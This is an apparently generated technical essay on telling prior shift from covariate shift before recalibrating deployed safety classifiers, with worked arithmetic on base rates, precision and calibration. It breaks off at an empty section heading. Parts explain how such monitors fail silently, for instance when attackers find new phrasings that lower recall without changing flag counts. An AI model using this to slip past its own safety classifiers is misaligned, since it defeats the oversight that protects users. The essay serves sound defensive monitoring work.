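# Telling Prior Shift from Covariate Shift Before Recalibrating a Safety Classifier

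## Scores, thresholds and base rates in a deployed safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that scores each request, reply or post for harm. The operator of a chatbot or social platform uses the score to block the item or send it to a human reviewer. Before deployment, the operator tunes the classifier on reference data, which people have labelled harmful or benign. After deployment, the classifier runs on live traffic, which is mostly unlabelled and may come to differ from the reference data. In prior shift, the share of harmful items changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability that any given input is harmful stays the same. Both shifts can trigger the same alarm, but they need opposite corrections.

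OpenAI offers one such classifier for free. Its moderation endpoint takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, along with a yes-or-no verdict for each category and one overall flag. OpenAI suggests that developers use the results to filter content, route requests to review or act against accounts that submit flagged material. It also advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

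When a classifier fires on a biology question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system hands the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. By August, Anthropic had retrained them, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests, and had checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research requests. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer interventions per coding session than under the earlier safeguards. Both percentages measure changes in how often classifiers fire, which alone does not show how much harm gets through.

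### From a score to a flag

The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the classifier misses fewer harmful items but flags more benign ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes making this tradeoff with a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably benign, so that fewer harmful requests get through.

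Operators typically choose the threshold by working backwards from a false-positive budget. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) define it as a quantile. For a 1% budget, the threshold is the score that 99% of a set of benign items do not exceed. The false-positive rate then stays within budget on benign items like those in the set, but it can be far higher on others. The team tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get round a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% budget on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran the detectors on benign prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. On the Llama-2 model, the MTK detector flagged 23.6% of those prompts, nearly five times its budget.

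A classifier can also refuse a smaller share of queries in deployment than on the data used to set its threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of two Anthropic systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one 0.038%. These are shares of all traffic, including harmful requests, so they are not false-positive rates. They do show how much the refusal rate at a fixed threshold can change when the text changes.

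### Precision and the base rate

Neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate tells a reviewer what to expect from the next flagged item. For that the reviewer needs precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, and precision depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful (also called prevalence or the class prior):

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

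When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, gives a worked case from an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service. A software company commissioned the evaluation, which used only synthetic messages. On English messages about social engineering (attempts to manipulate someone into handing over money or access), the service flagged 92.5% of harmful cases and 4.3% of harmless ones. Precision was 95.7% on the test set, about half of which was harmful. At a base rate of 1%, the same two rates imply a precision of about 18%, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%.

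*Bielik Guard* (2026) tested several classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small multilingual model, flagged 19.37% of them, and only 11.4% of those flags were correct, even though annotators judged each classifier by its own list of forbidden categories. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, compares this result with test sets in which 43.7% or even 100% of the items are harmful, where a detector that flags freely looks strong. It concludes that each result is correct for the data it was measured on. A precision figure is therefore close to useless without the base rate.

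Precision is a single figure for everything above the threshold, while the calibration curve gives, for each score, the share of items with that score that are harmful, written P(y|score). Engineers usually group scores into bins and plot the observed share against the score, in what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a reliability diagram. If the scores are well calibrated, about thirty of every hundred items that score 0.30 are harmful. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) makes a claim about calibration, that the new scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. A classifier can be good at ranking harmful items above benign ones and still be poorly calibrated. In the tests of *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the open models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but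 their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of a lesser-known rival.

The calibration curve depends on the base rate, just as precision does. Suppose harmful requests rise from 0.5% to 1.5% of traffic, while the mix of requests within the harmful and benign classes stays the same. The odds that an item is harmful then roughly triple at every score. If a score of 0.30 used to correspond to a 30% chance of harm, it now corresponds to about 56%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. OpenAI tells developers that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. Developers can watch for those upgrades, but no version number marks a change in traffic.

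### Why nobody sees the error

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) describes the failure of an outdated classifier as silent, because accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% with no signal unless true labels arrive. In production, true labels typically do not arrive in real time, so a periodic evaluation may find the problem days or weeks later. Labelling every item as it comes in would require a person or a strong judge model to apply the full policy to each one. This would make the classifier unnecessary, and Sandoval and Topcu (2026) regard it as impractical on live traffic in *Regime-Conditional Verification*.

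Human judgement is also slow in the categories that depend on it most. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long the social network Bluesky took to label posts. The median was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for the label "rude", a difference the paper attributes to greater reliance on people for the subtler categories. User complaints fill in only some of what is missing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that people under-report many harms and do not report content they went looking for, and that rare categories yield too few reports to track.

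Any labels an operator collects tend to come from flagged items, because reviewers are already reading those. Such labels measure precision but not missed harm. *Bielik Guard* reports no true-positive rates on its 3,000 prompts because its annotators read only texts that a classifier had flagged. In the Bluesky paper, annotators agreed with 83.7% of the labels the service had applied, a respectable precision. But when they read 1,000 posts drawn at random, they judged 4.5 times as many harmful as the service had, which puts the service's true-positive rate at about 22%.

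A July 2025 version of Microsoft's guide to monitoring content filters on Azure lists dashboard metrics for the number of blocked requests, the block rate, and breakdowns of both by harm category and severity. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists the number of requests, the number in which the guardrail intervened, latency and errors. Neither list includes precision or missed harm, which can't be measured without labels. Microsoft's guide adds that the block rate helps customers "understand trends of harmful requests from users", but it is a reliable guide to those trends only if the classifier's error rates stay constant. Sandoval and Topcu identify one way it can mislead, which is that harm the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic and leaves the block count unchanged.

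Published test results cannot replace the missing labels either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) reports evaluations from September 2024 and states that they do not cover more recent datasets.

### Three changes in traffic

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. Its classifier has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 4,000 harmful requests and misses 1,000. It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 benign requests. The dashboard therefore records 13,950 flags, and precision is 28.7%. Now suppose the traffic changes in one of three ways.

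In Change A, the share of harmful requests triples to 1.5%. Harmful and benign requests each look as they did before, so neither error rate changes.

In Change B, the share of harmful requests stays at 0.5%, but 10,000 of the benign requests, about 1% of them, now have wording that makes them score exactly as harmful ones do. This could happen if a television thriller led viewers to ask a chatbot about the show's poisoning plot. The classifier flags 80% of these requests and 1% of the other benign requests, so the overall false-positive rate rises to 1.79%.

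In Change C, the share of harmful requests doubles to 1% while the people sending them find new phrasings, which lowers the true-positive rate to 40%.

| | Harmful requests | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flags | Harmful flags | Precision | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 5,000 | 80% | 1% | 13,950 | 4,000 | 28.7% | 1,000 |
| Change A | 15,000 | 80% | 1% | 21,850 | 12,000 | 54.9% | 3,000 |
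| Change B | 5,000 | 80% | 1.79% | 21,850 | 4,000 | 18.3% | 1,000 |
| Change C | 10,000 | 40% | 1% | 13,900 | 4,000 | 28.8% | 6,000 |

An operator can see only the flag count on the dashboard, and it is the same under Changes A and B. The full distribution of scores is also the same. Under both changes, 15,000 requests have scores typical of harm and 985,000 have scores typical of ordinary benign traffic, but under Change B, 10,000 of those 15,000 requests are benign. Adding a second threshold or replacing the count with a histogram of scores would therefore not help the operator tell the two changes apart.

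Change C is worse because it is hard to detect from the flags. The total falls by 50, while chance alone moves a daily count of this size by more than a hundred. Reviewers still find the usual 4,000 harmful requests in the flagged queue, and precision barely changes. But the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 1,000 to 6,000.

Mistaking one cause for the other can lead the operator to the wrong response. Suppose the operator sends flagged requests to review while most are benign and blocks them outright once more than half are harmful. One morning, flags rise by 57%. If the operator attributes the rise to Change A but the cause is Change B, they will wrongly conclude that precision has passed one half and start blocking, which will turn away 17,850 benign requests a day to stop 4,000 harmful ones. If they instead mistake Change A for Change B, they will raise the threshold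 to shorten the review queue just as harmful requests have tripled.

Automatic drift alarms do not remove the ambiguity. Leong's monitor compares recent scores with stored reference scores and raises an alarm when the two distributions diverge. Leong notes that in the benchmark, where the shifted streams are mostly harmful prompts and the reference is benign, an alarm responds to a change in the mix of harmful and benign prompts as well as to a change in wording. At best, then, the operator learns that something has changed. What evidence would show whether the proportion of harmful prompts or the wording changed, and how much of that evidence can come from scores alone, before anyone pays for labels?

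## Prior shift and covariate shift defined

Let x stand for the full text of a request and y for its label, harmful or benign. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability that a request drawn at random from the traffic has text x and label y. Probability theory offers two ways to split it into factors:

P(x,y) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x,y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

The first line describes traffic as drawing a label, which is harmful with probability equal to the base rate, and then drawing a text from all the texts with that label. The second line describes drawing a text first and then labeling it harmful with the probability that such a text is harmful. Both lines describe any one day's traffic equally well. The difference matters only when traffic changes, because each line contains a different factor that may have stayed the same.

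In **prior shift**, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. The base rate moves, while harmful requests look, as a group, just as they did, and so do benign ones. In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The mix of texts moves, while any given text is as likely to be harmful as it was before. ("Covariates" is the statisticians' word for inputs.)

The literature has several names for prior shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists "label shift" and "class-prior change". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) adds "target shift", "global drift" and "distribution drift", the last of which a reader could easily take to mean any change. An operator buying a tool advertised as handling drift should therefore ask which factor its makers assume is fixed.

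Each definition fixes one factor and moves another. What happens to the remaining two follows from the arithmetic, though not always fully:

| | Base rate, P(y) | Look of harmful and of benign items, P(x given y) | Mix of inputs, P(x) | Harm probability of a given input, P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Changes | Fixed | Changes as a result | Generally changes as a result |
| Covariate shift | May or may not change | Usually changes | Changes | Fixed |

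Prior shift changes P(y|x), as the last cell of its row shows. González and colleagues remark that P(y|x) seems at first as if it should stay fixed, because the meaning of each class has not changed. Suppose a policy counts a request as harmful when the sender means to hurt someone. Worried parents and would-be poisoners can use exactly the same words to ask which household chemicals one must never mix. If the number of poisoners triples and everyone goes on writing as before, the request is more likely than before to come from a poisoner, although the policy has not changed.

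In the covariate-shift row, the base rate can change or stay the same. It stays at 0.5% in Change B, where the new wording comes entirely from benign users. If the texts that become more common are more likely than average to be harmful, the base rate rises, but the change is still covariate shift. González and colleagues call this case "mixed" covariate shift. A higher base rate therefore doesn't prove prior shift. Some changes also meet both definitions, and others meet neither.

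Whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label can suggest which definition to try first. Wu and Resnick (2024) illustrate this with online product reviews in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a framework for estimating how common a class is from a classifier's scores. A reviewer's opinion on whether to recommend the product exists before the review and shapes its words, so the label causes the text and prior shift is the natural assumption. Other people judge whether the review is helpful by reading it, so the text causes the label and covariate shift is the natural assumption. Safety labels can be of either kind. A label for whether the sender was planning an attack resembles the reviewer's opinion, while a label for whether a post breaks a rule on insults resembles the readers' judgement.

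The story is only a guide, because the probability of a label given the text may stay fixed one month and change the next. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that an analyst who has labels only for the old data cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift using data alone, so live traffic by itself will not show which one has occurred.

### What survives prior shift

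The true-positive rate is the sum of P(x|harmful) over every text x that the classifier scores above the threshold. The classifier has not changed, so the same texts score above the threshold, and under prior shift P(x|harmful) is also unchanged. The true-positive rate therefore stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the false-positive rate, with P(x|benign) in place of P(x|harmful).

This holds at every threshold, so the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The classifier's ability to rank items doesn't change either. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one. That chance depends only on the score distributions within the two classes, not on each class's share of the day's traffic.

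Precision does depend on those numbers, and the dependence is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of a probability to its complement:

odds that a flagged item is harmful = odds that any item is harmful × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The ratio in the last bracket is the likelihood ratio of a flag. For the classifier in the running example, it is 80% ÷ 1%, or 80. Before any change, there are 199 benign requests for each harmful one, so the odds that a flagged request is harmful are 80 to 199, and precision is 28.7%. In Change A, there are 65.7 benign requests for each harmful one, so the odds become 80 to 65.7, and precision rises to 54.9% with no improvement in the classifier.

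Precision exceeds one half only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of benign items per harmful one, which is hard to achieve when harm is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to tools that predict violent crime by people awaiting trial. For most of its "high-risk" flags to be right, a tool needs a likelihood ratio above 49 at a base rate of 2% and above 19 at 5%, the usual range. Across the range of likelihood ratios that studies report for COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, most such flags are wrong.

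Calibration fails under prior shift even when the classifier is the best possible predictor for the original data. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated two classes of equal size and used each item's exact probability of belonging to class 1 as its score. They then drew new data in which class 1 made up 80% of the items. Far more than half of the new items scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 belonged to class 1, whereas about half would have if the score were still calibrated.

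González and colleagues note in a footnote that calibration is a relation between a classifier and a particular sample, so a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two samples that differ by prior shift. A report that a safety classifier "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it names the sample.

### The correction for a new base rate

Because prior shift moves only the base rate, one can calculate how far each probability should move. Bayes' rule, written in odds, has two factors:

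P(harmful|x) ÷ P(benign|x) = [P(x|harmful) ÷ P(x|benign)] × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

Write this equation once for the reference data and once for live traffic. The first bracket measures how much more typical the text is of harmful requests than of benign ones. Under prior shift it has the same value in both equations, so dividing one equation by the other removes it. What remains is the correction:

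new odds = old odds × [new base rate ÷ (1 − new base rate)] ÷ [old base rate ÷ (1 − old base rate)]

In Change A, the base rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The base-rate odds rise from 0.005 ÷ 0.995 = 0.00503 to 0.015 ÷ 0.985 = 0.01523, a factor of 3.03. A calibrated score of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1. Multiplying by 3.03 gives odds of 3.03, or a probability of 3.03 ÷ 4.03 = 0.75.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives the correction for any number of classes. It multiplies the old probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the score of 0.50 in Change A, the harmful side becomes 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 and the benign side 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.495. Dividing 1.5 by the sum, 1.995, gives 0.75 again.

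Saerens and colleagues were motivated by the case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then apply the resulting model to a population where few people are sick. Evaluators of safety classifiers often do much the same when they build a test set that is half harmful. Saerens and colleagues state that the correction is valid in such cases only if whoever assembled the sample picked examples by label alone, without regard to content. A test set of unusually blatant harmful prompts fails this condition, and correcting for the base rate will not fix the problem.

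The formula has since appeared in several notations. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write it as a chain of "odds multiplications" for adapting medical risk scores to a new patient population. Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, describes the likelihood ratio as the conditional odds (of harm given the text) divided by the unconditional odds (of harm overall). The correction works whenever this ratio is the same in live traffic as in the reference data, which prior shift guarantees.

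An operator rarely knows the true P(harmful|x) for a text and has only a score. The derivation still holds with the score in place of x, because prior shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class either. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this for scores grouped into bins. If 50% of the items in a bin used to be harmful, the formula gives the share that is harmful now.

The formula corrects probabilities, so a raw score has to pass through the old calibration curve first. If items with a raw score of 0.50 were harmful 10% of the time, the old odds are 1 to 9, and the corrected probability in Change A is 0.25. Correcting the raw score directly would give 0.75. The correction also magnifies errors in the old curve. If a bin's true rate of harm was 1% but the reference data showed 2%, the correction turns these into 3.0% and 5.8%, so a gap of one percentage point becomes a gap of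 nearly three. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound this effect by a multiple of the ratio between the largest and smallest class weights, and that ratio is the same 3.03 in Change A. Estimating the new base rate adds its own error, which they bound separately.

The correction raises every score in Change A but preserves their order, so the true-positive and false-positive rates at the corresponding new threshold are unchanged. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* proves the matching result for order-preserving recalibration in general. Recalibration makes the probabilities accurate, which matters when setting a threshold by the expected loss from mistakes, but it does not help the classifier separate harmful requests from benign ones.

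### Why covariate shift can move the calibration curve

Under prior shift, what holds for texts also holds for scores. It is tempting to expect the same of covariate shift: if each text keeps its probability of being harmful, surely each score does too. Wu and Resnick show why this does not follow. Take all the inputs z that receive a particular score. The share of harmful items at that score is an average over them:

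P(harmful|score) = sum over z of P(harmful|z) × P(z|score)

Under covariate shift, each input's probability of being harmful stays the same, but the mix of inputs that share a score can change. When that mix changes, the average probability of harm at that score generally changes too.

Wu and Resnick illustrate this with only two inputs, z1 and z2, that receive the same score. z1 is much more common in the old data, and z2 is much more common in the new data. Suppose z1 is harmful 90% of the time and z2 10% of the time, and z1 makes up three quarters of the old items at that score. The share of those items that are harmful is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the proportions reverse in the new data, the share falls to 0.30. The same score now corresponds to a much lower chance of harm, even though the classifier and the harmfulness of each input haven't changed.

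Change B has the same structure. The classifier gives the same scores to a question about the television thriller and a real request for help with a poisoning, though a reader who sees the full text can tell them apart. Questions about the thriller have become common, but they would always have been benign, so P(y|x) has not changed.

To find out what a score of 0.50 means after Change B, consider a narrow band of scores around 0.50 that contains 4% of harmful requests. Before the change, that is 200 harmful requests a day, and because the score was calibrated, the band also contains 200 benign ones. After the change, the 5,000 harmful requests still supply 200. Ordinary benign requests fall from 995,000 to 985,000 and supply 198. The 10,000 questions about the thriller score exactly as harmful requests do, so 4% of them, or 400, land in the band.

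| Requests scoring about 0.50 | Harmful | Ordinary benign | Questions about the thriller | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Change A | 600 | 198 | 0 | 798 | 0.75 |
| Change B | 200 | 198 | 400 | 798 | 0.25 |

A score that used to mean a 50% chance of harm should now be 0.75 in Change A and 0.25 in Change B. An operator who assumes prior shift during Change B would raise the score to 0.75, which is three times the true figure and worse than leaving the classifier alone.

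The choice of a 4% band makes no difference to the result, and neither does the choice of 0.50. At any score, Changes A and B produce the same total number of requests, and Change A has three times as many harmful ones among them. The correct probability in Change B is therefore always exactly one third of the correct probability in Change A:

| Calibrated score before the change | Correct value in Change A | Correct value in Change B |
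|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

In Change B, no score corresponds to more than a one-in-three chance of harm, because two thirds of the requests the classifier scores as most harmful are now about a television programme. Calibration changes little at low scores, where ordinary benign traffic still dominates. It worsens mostly at high scores, which an operator is most likely to act on without further review.

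The odds formula cannot describe this pattern. The base rate has not moved in Change B, so the formula's factor is 1 and it would leave every score as it was. No other single factor would correct every score either, because the odds need multiplying by about 0.8 at a score of 0.10, by a third at 0.50, and by about a twentieth at 0.90.

### When covariate shift needs no correction

Covariate shift does not always damage calibration, even when it changes the mix of inputs at a given score. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that the calibration curve stays the same if and only if, at each score, the average of P(y|x) over the inputs with that score is the same in the new data as in the old.

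In their example, each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the old data and 0.5 in the new data. The inputs −1 and 1 both receive a score of 0.75. The input −1 makes up about 73% of the items with that score in the old data and about 27% in the new data. Each of the two inputs has a 0.5 probability of being positive, so the share of positives at that score stays at 0.5, and the score is too high by the same amount before and after the shift. If the probabilities were 0.9 at −1 and 0.1 at 1, the share would drop from 0.68 to 0.32.

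An operator usually cannot check this condition, because it involves the probability of harm for live inputs that nobody has labelled. However, the condition is guaranteed to hold under any change in the mix of inputs if the score captures everything about an input that bears on harm and the new inputs lie within what the reference data covered.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls prior shift "robust" and covariate shift "fragile". If we replace the full inputs with a summary, such as a score or a flag, prior shift remains prior shift, but covariate shift may not remain covariate shift. Tasche proves that it does so for every possible change in the mix of covered inputs if and only if the summary is *sufficient*, meaning that the full input adds no information about the label beyond what the summary provides. For a safety classifier's score to be sufficient,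 all texts with the same score must have the same probability of being harmful.

Sufficiency allows many inputs to share a score as long as they are equally likely to be harmful. Wu and Resnick mention a stricter case in which each score belongs to only one input, so there is no mix to change. Sufficiency also doesn't require the score to be calibrated, because a calibration curve can fix that afterwards. Even so, most classifiers can't meet it. A model that did would reduce every possible request to one number and give a film fan and a poisoner the same score only if their words gave a reader equal cause for alarm, which would make it close to a perfect judge of the text.

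A slang term shows how the requirement fails. Suppose a few drug dealers use an innocent-looking word for their product, and the classifier has not learned what it means. In the reference data, 1,000 messages score about 0.02, and 20 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. Ten of the 1,000 contain the word, and nine of those ten are harmful. The other 990 include 11 harmful messages. Then more dealers adopt the word, and it becomes twenty times as common. Now 200 messages contain the word, 180 of them harmful, and the other 990 are unchanged, so a message that scores 0.02 has a 16% chance of being harmful. A message containing the word is as likely to be harmful as before, so this is covariate shift by the definition, but the classifier misses most of the new harmful messages because their scores remain low.

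Reducing a score further, to a flag, loses still more information. Tasche gives an example in which a single number describes each item. In the old data, 30% of items are positive. The values of positive items follow a bell curve centred on 1.5, and those of negative items follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the new data, the values of all items together centre on 2.5. Because the number is sufficient, its calibration curve does not change, and averaging that curve over the new items gives the true share of positives, about 76%. If the analyst instead keeps only a flag for values above 0.75, 59% of flagged items and 11% of unflagged items in the old data are positive. Applying those two percentages to the new data gives an estimate of 56%, and no threshold raises it above about 65%.

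Precision rises because the new items above the threshold lie further above it than the old ones did, so a larger share of them are positive. Covariate shift can change the precision of a safety classifier's flagged queue even with an ideal score, whose calibration curve it leaves intact, because precision averages over everything above the threshold. A change in precision alone therefore doesn't show that the scores need recalibrating.

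**The reference data covered the new inputs.** We can establish sufficiency only where we have examples. Tasche restricts his theorem to new data whose inputs could all have appeared in the old data, a condition called absolute continuity. If live traffic contains inputs that had no chance of appearing in the reference data, the probability that they are harmful may well exist, but nobody can learn it from the reference data, however large.

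A new language is the clearest case. A chatbot might have reference data only in English and Polish, then launch in Vietnam. A bilingual reviewer would judge a Vietnamese request for a poison recipe just as harshly as its English equivalent, so P(y|x) has not changed in any sense that matters to the policy. The classifier will still score the Vietnamese text, but whether a score of 0.05 means a 5% or a 50% chance of harm depends on how the model generalizes from other languages, and the old labels provide no evidence about that.

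Less dramatic versions are common. Wu and Resnick point out that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and that researchers have since applied it to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They also note that terms that appear after training can cause more frequent errors. The slang example above also belongs here if the word is too new to appear in the reference data. The preface to Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) raises the same question about a spam filter that takes years to develop, by which time the spam has changed.

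In that book's opening chapter, Amos Storkey makes the more optimistic claim that covariate shift is not an issue if the conditional model, the model of P(y|x), is true. This is correct, and it combines the two requirements into one, since a model that is right about every text is right about the new ones too. But it is of little use to an operator, who can check the model only on labelled texts. González and colleagues describe the usual failure, in which the model is poor in some region of the inputs because that region was scarce in training, and the region then becomes common.

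Tasche (2023) gives a formula for the new calibration curve under covariate shift. The curve's new value at a given score is the weighted share of harmful items among the old labelled items with that score. Each item's weight, called its importance weight, is the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old frequency. The curve stays the same exactly when the weights are uncorrelated with the labels among items with the same score.

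Suppose that two of the 200 benign reference items in Change B's band around 0.50 were questions about poisonings in detective novels, which we can treat as the same kind of input as questions about the thriller. The band now contains 400 such questions, so each of the two old items gets a weight of 200, and everything else keeps a weight of about 1. The weighted share is 200 ÷ (200 + 198 + 400), or 0.25, which is correct but depends on only two items. With the same weight of 200 per item, the formula would have given 0.33 if the reference sample had included one such question, and 0.20 if it had included three. With none, it would have given the old value of 0.50, and nothing in the calculation would have shown that anything was missing.

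## Changes that fit both definitions or neither

Prior shift keeps P(x|y) fixed, and covariate shift keeps P(y|x) fixed. A change in traffic can keep both fixed or alter both, and both cases occur in content safety. Sometimes the right name for a change depends more on what the labels record than on the traffic.

### When the text settles the label

González and colleagues give a simple example of a change that fits both definitions. Each item is a single number. Positive items are spread evenly between a and b, negative items are spread evenly between c and d, and the two ranges do not overlap. Suppose positive items become more common. Each class is still spread evenly over its own range, so P(x|y) has not changed and this is prior shift. Any number between a and b is still certain to be positive, and any number between c and d is still certain to be negative, so P(y|x) has not changed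 and this is also covariate shift.

In the odds formula, a new base rate multiplies every text's odds of harm by the same factor, 3.03 in Change A. Covariate shift requires those odds to stay the same, which is possible only if they are zero or infinite. A change in the base rate therefore meets both definitions only if every text is either certainly harmful or certainly benign and the mix of texts within each class stays the same.

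González and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring covariate shift in their experiments to change P(x|y) as well. An operator who meets the overlap in practice should treat it as prior shift, because even if a careful reader could sort every request that scores around 0.50 without error, the classifier gives harmful and harmless ones the same score. Change A still raises the right probability for that score to 0.75, although no single text has become more or less likely to be harmful. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, also recommends label-shift methods for the overlap, because they work with labels, which take few values, while covariate-shift methods have to work with whole inputs.

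Relabelling gives a rough measure of how often a prompt's text is enough to tell whether it is harmful. Annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and agreed with the original label on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%), which disguise a harmful aim with innocent framing, than among the rest (7.0%). Some of this disagreement must be error in one set of labels, so it overstates how many prompts are ambiguous.

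Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists examples on which language models acting as annotators disagreed, including a question about the usual price of bribing a high-school sports referee. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers graded intent from the prompt alone and needed a middle grade, "dual-use", for requests that seem legitimate but could do harm depending on the detail. The two definitions nearly coincide for blatant requests but differ for dual-use ones.

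### Whether the harm or the text comes first

The usual advice for choosing between the definitions is to ask what causes what. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the argument for this in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into its effect carry no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In their handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. People may write more 7s next year without drawing them differently.

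When the label causes the text, the mechanism is P(x|y), which should stay fixed while P(y) changes, giving prior shift. When the text causes the label, the mechanism is P(y|x), which should stay fixed while P(x) changes, giving covariate shift.

Safety labels can seem to record either an aim that precedes the text or a judgement that follows it. Wu and Resnick treat toxicity on social media as a judgement, because the writer's words cause readers to see a message as toxic. Card and Smith (2018) argue in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* that most text annotation projects also collect judgements, since researchers devise the categories and the writers may not have had them in mind.

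The same type of label can cause the text in some examples and result from it in others. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sort common language tasks by causal direction and put intent classification in a mixed group. The intent causes the text if writers state it before writing, but the text causes the label if other people annotate the intent afterwards. They add that researchers often pool datasets of both kinds without regard to direction. A safety team does the same when it mixes prompts that its testers wrote to be harmful with user prompts that annotators judged later.

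Even the standard example of a label that comes first is open to doubt. Jin and colleagues class the sentiment of a product review as a cause of its text. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing each review's star rating with the sentiment of its sentences. A rating close to the average of all the sentences suggested that the writer had weighed the points before deciding. A rating closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one suggested that the writer had decided quickly and then justified the decision. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. The measure is indirect, since nobody asked the reviewers, and it puts every review in one group or the other, so a split near one half is weak evidence for any particular mixture. Still, the results count against assuming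 a single direction for a whole dataset.

In moderation, the two directions often form one chain, in which an aim produces a text and the text produces an annotator's label. The same change in traffic then fits the definitions of both prior shift and covariate shift. For example, the earlier question about household chemicals might come from 90 worried parents and 10 would-be poisoners each day until the number of poisoners triples.

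- If the label records the sender's aim, this is prior shift, and the question's probability of harm rises from 10% to 25%.
- If the label records an annotator's reading of the text under a policy that permits the question, it was benign before and is benign now. P(y|x) has not moved, so this is covariate shift.

An operator should therefore find out what the reference labels record before asking about causes in the world. Most record a reader's judgement of the text, which favours covariate shift, but prior shift can also hold if readers are certain of the label for every text.

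The independence assumption is also weaker here than in handwriting. Schölkopf and colleagues find it plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it", but people who want harmful answers do care how a system treats them. Jin and colleagues mention a mild version of the problem, in which someone who knows the person answering adjusts the question to suit them. If harmful requests rise because a new jailbreak is circulating, the base rate and the wording change together, and the causal argument does not help.

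### Harmful requests in new words

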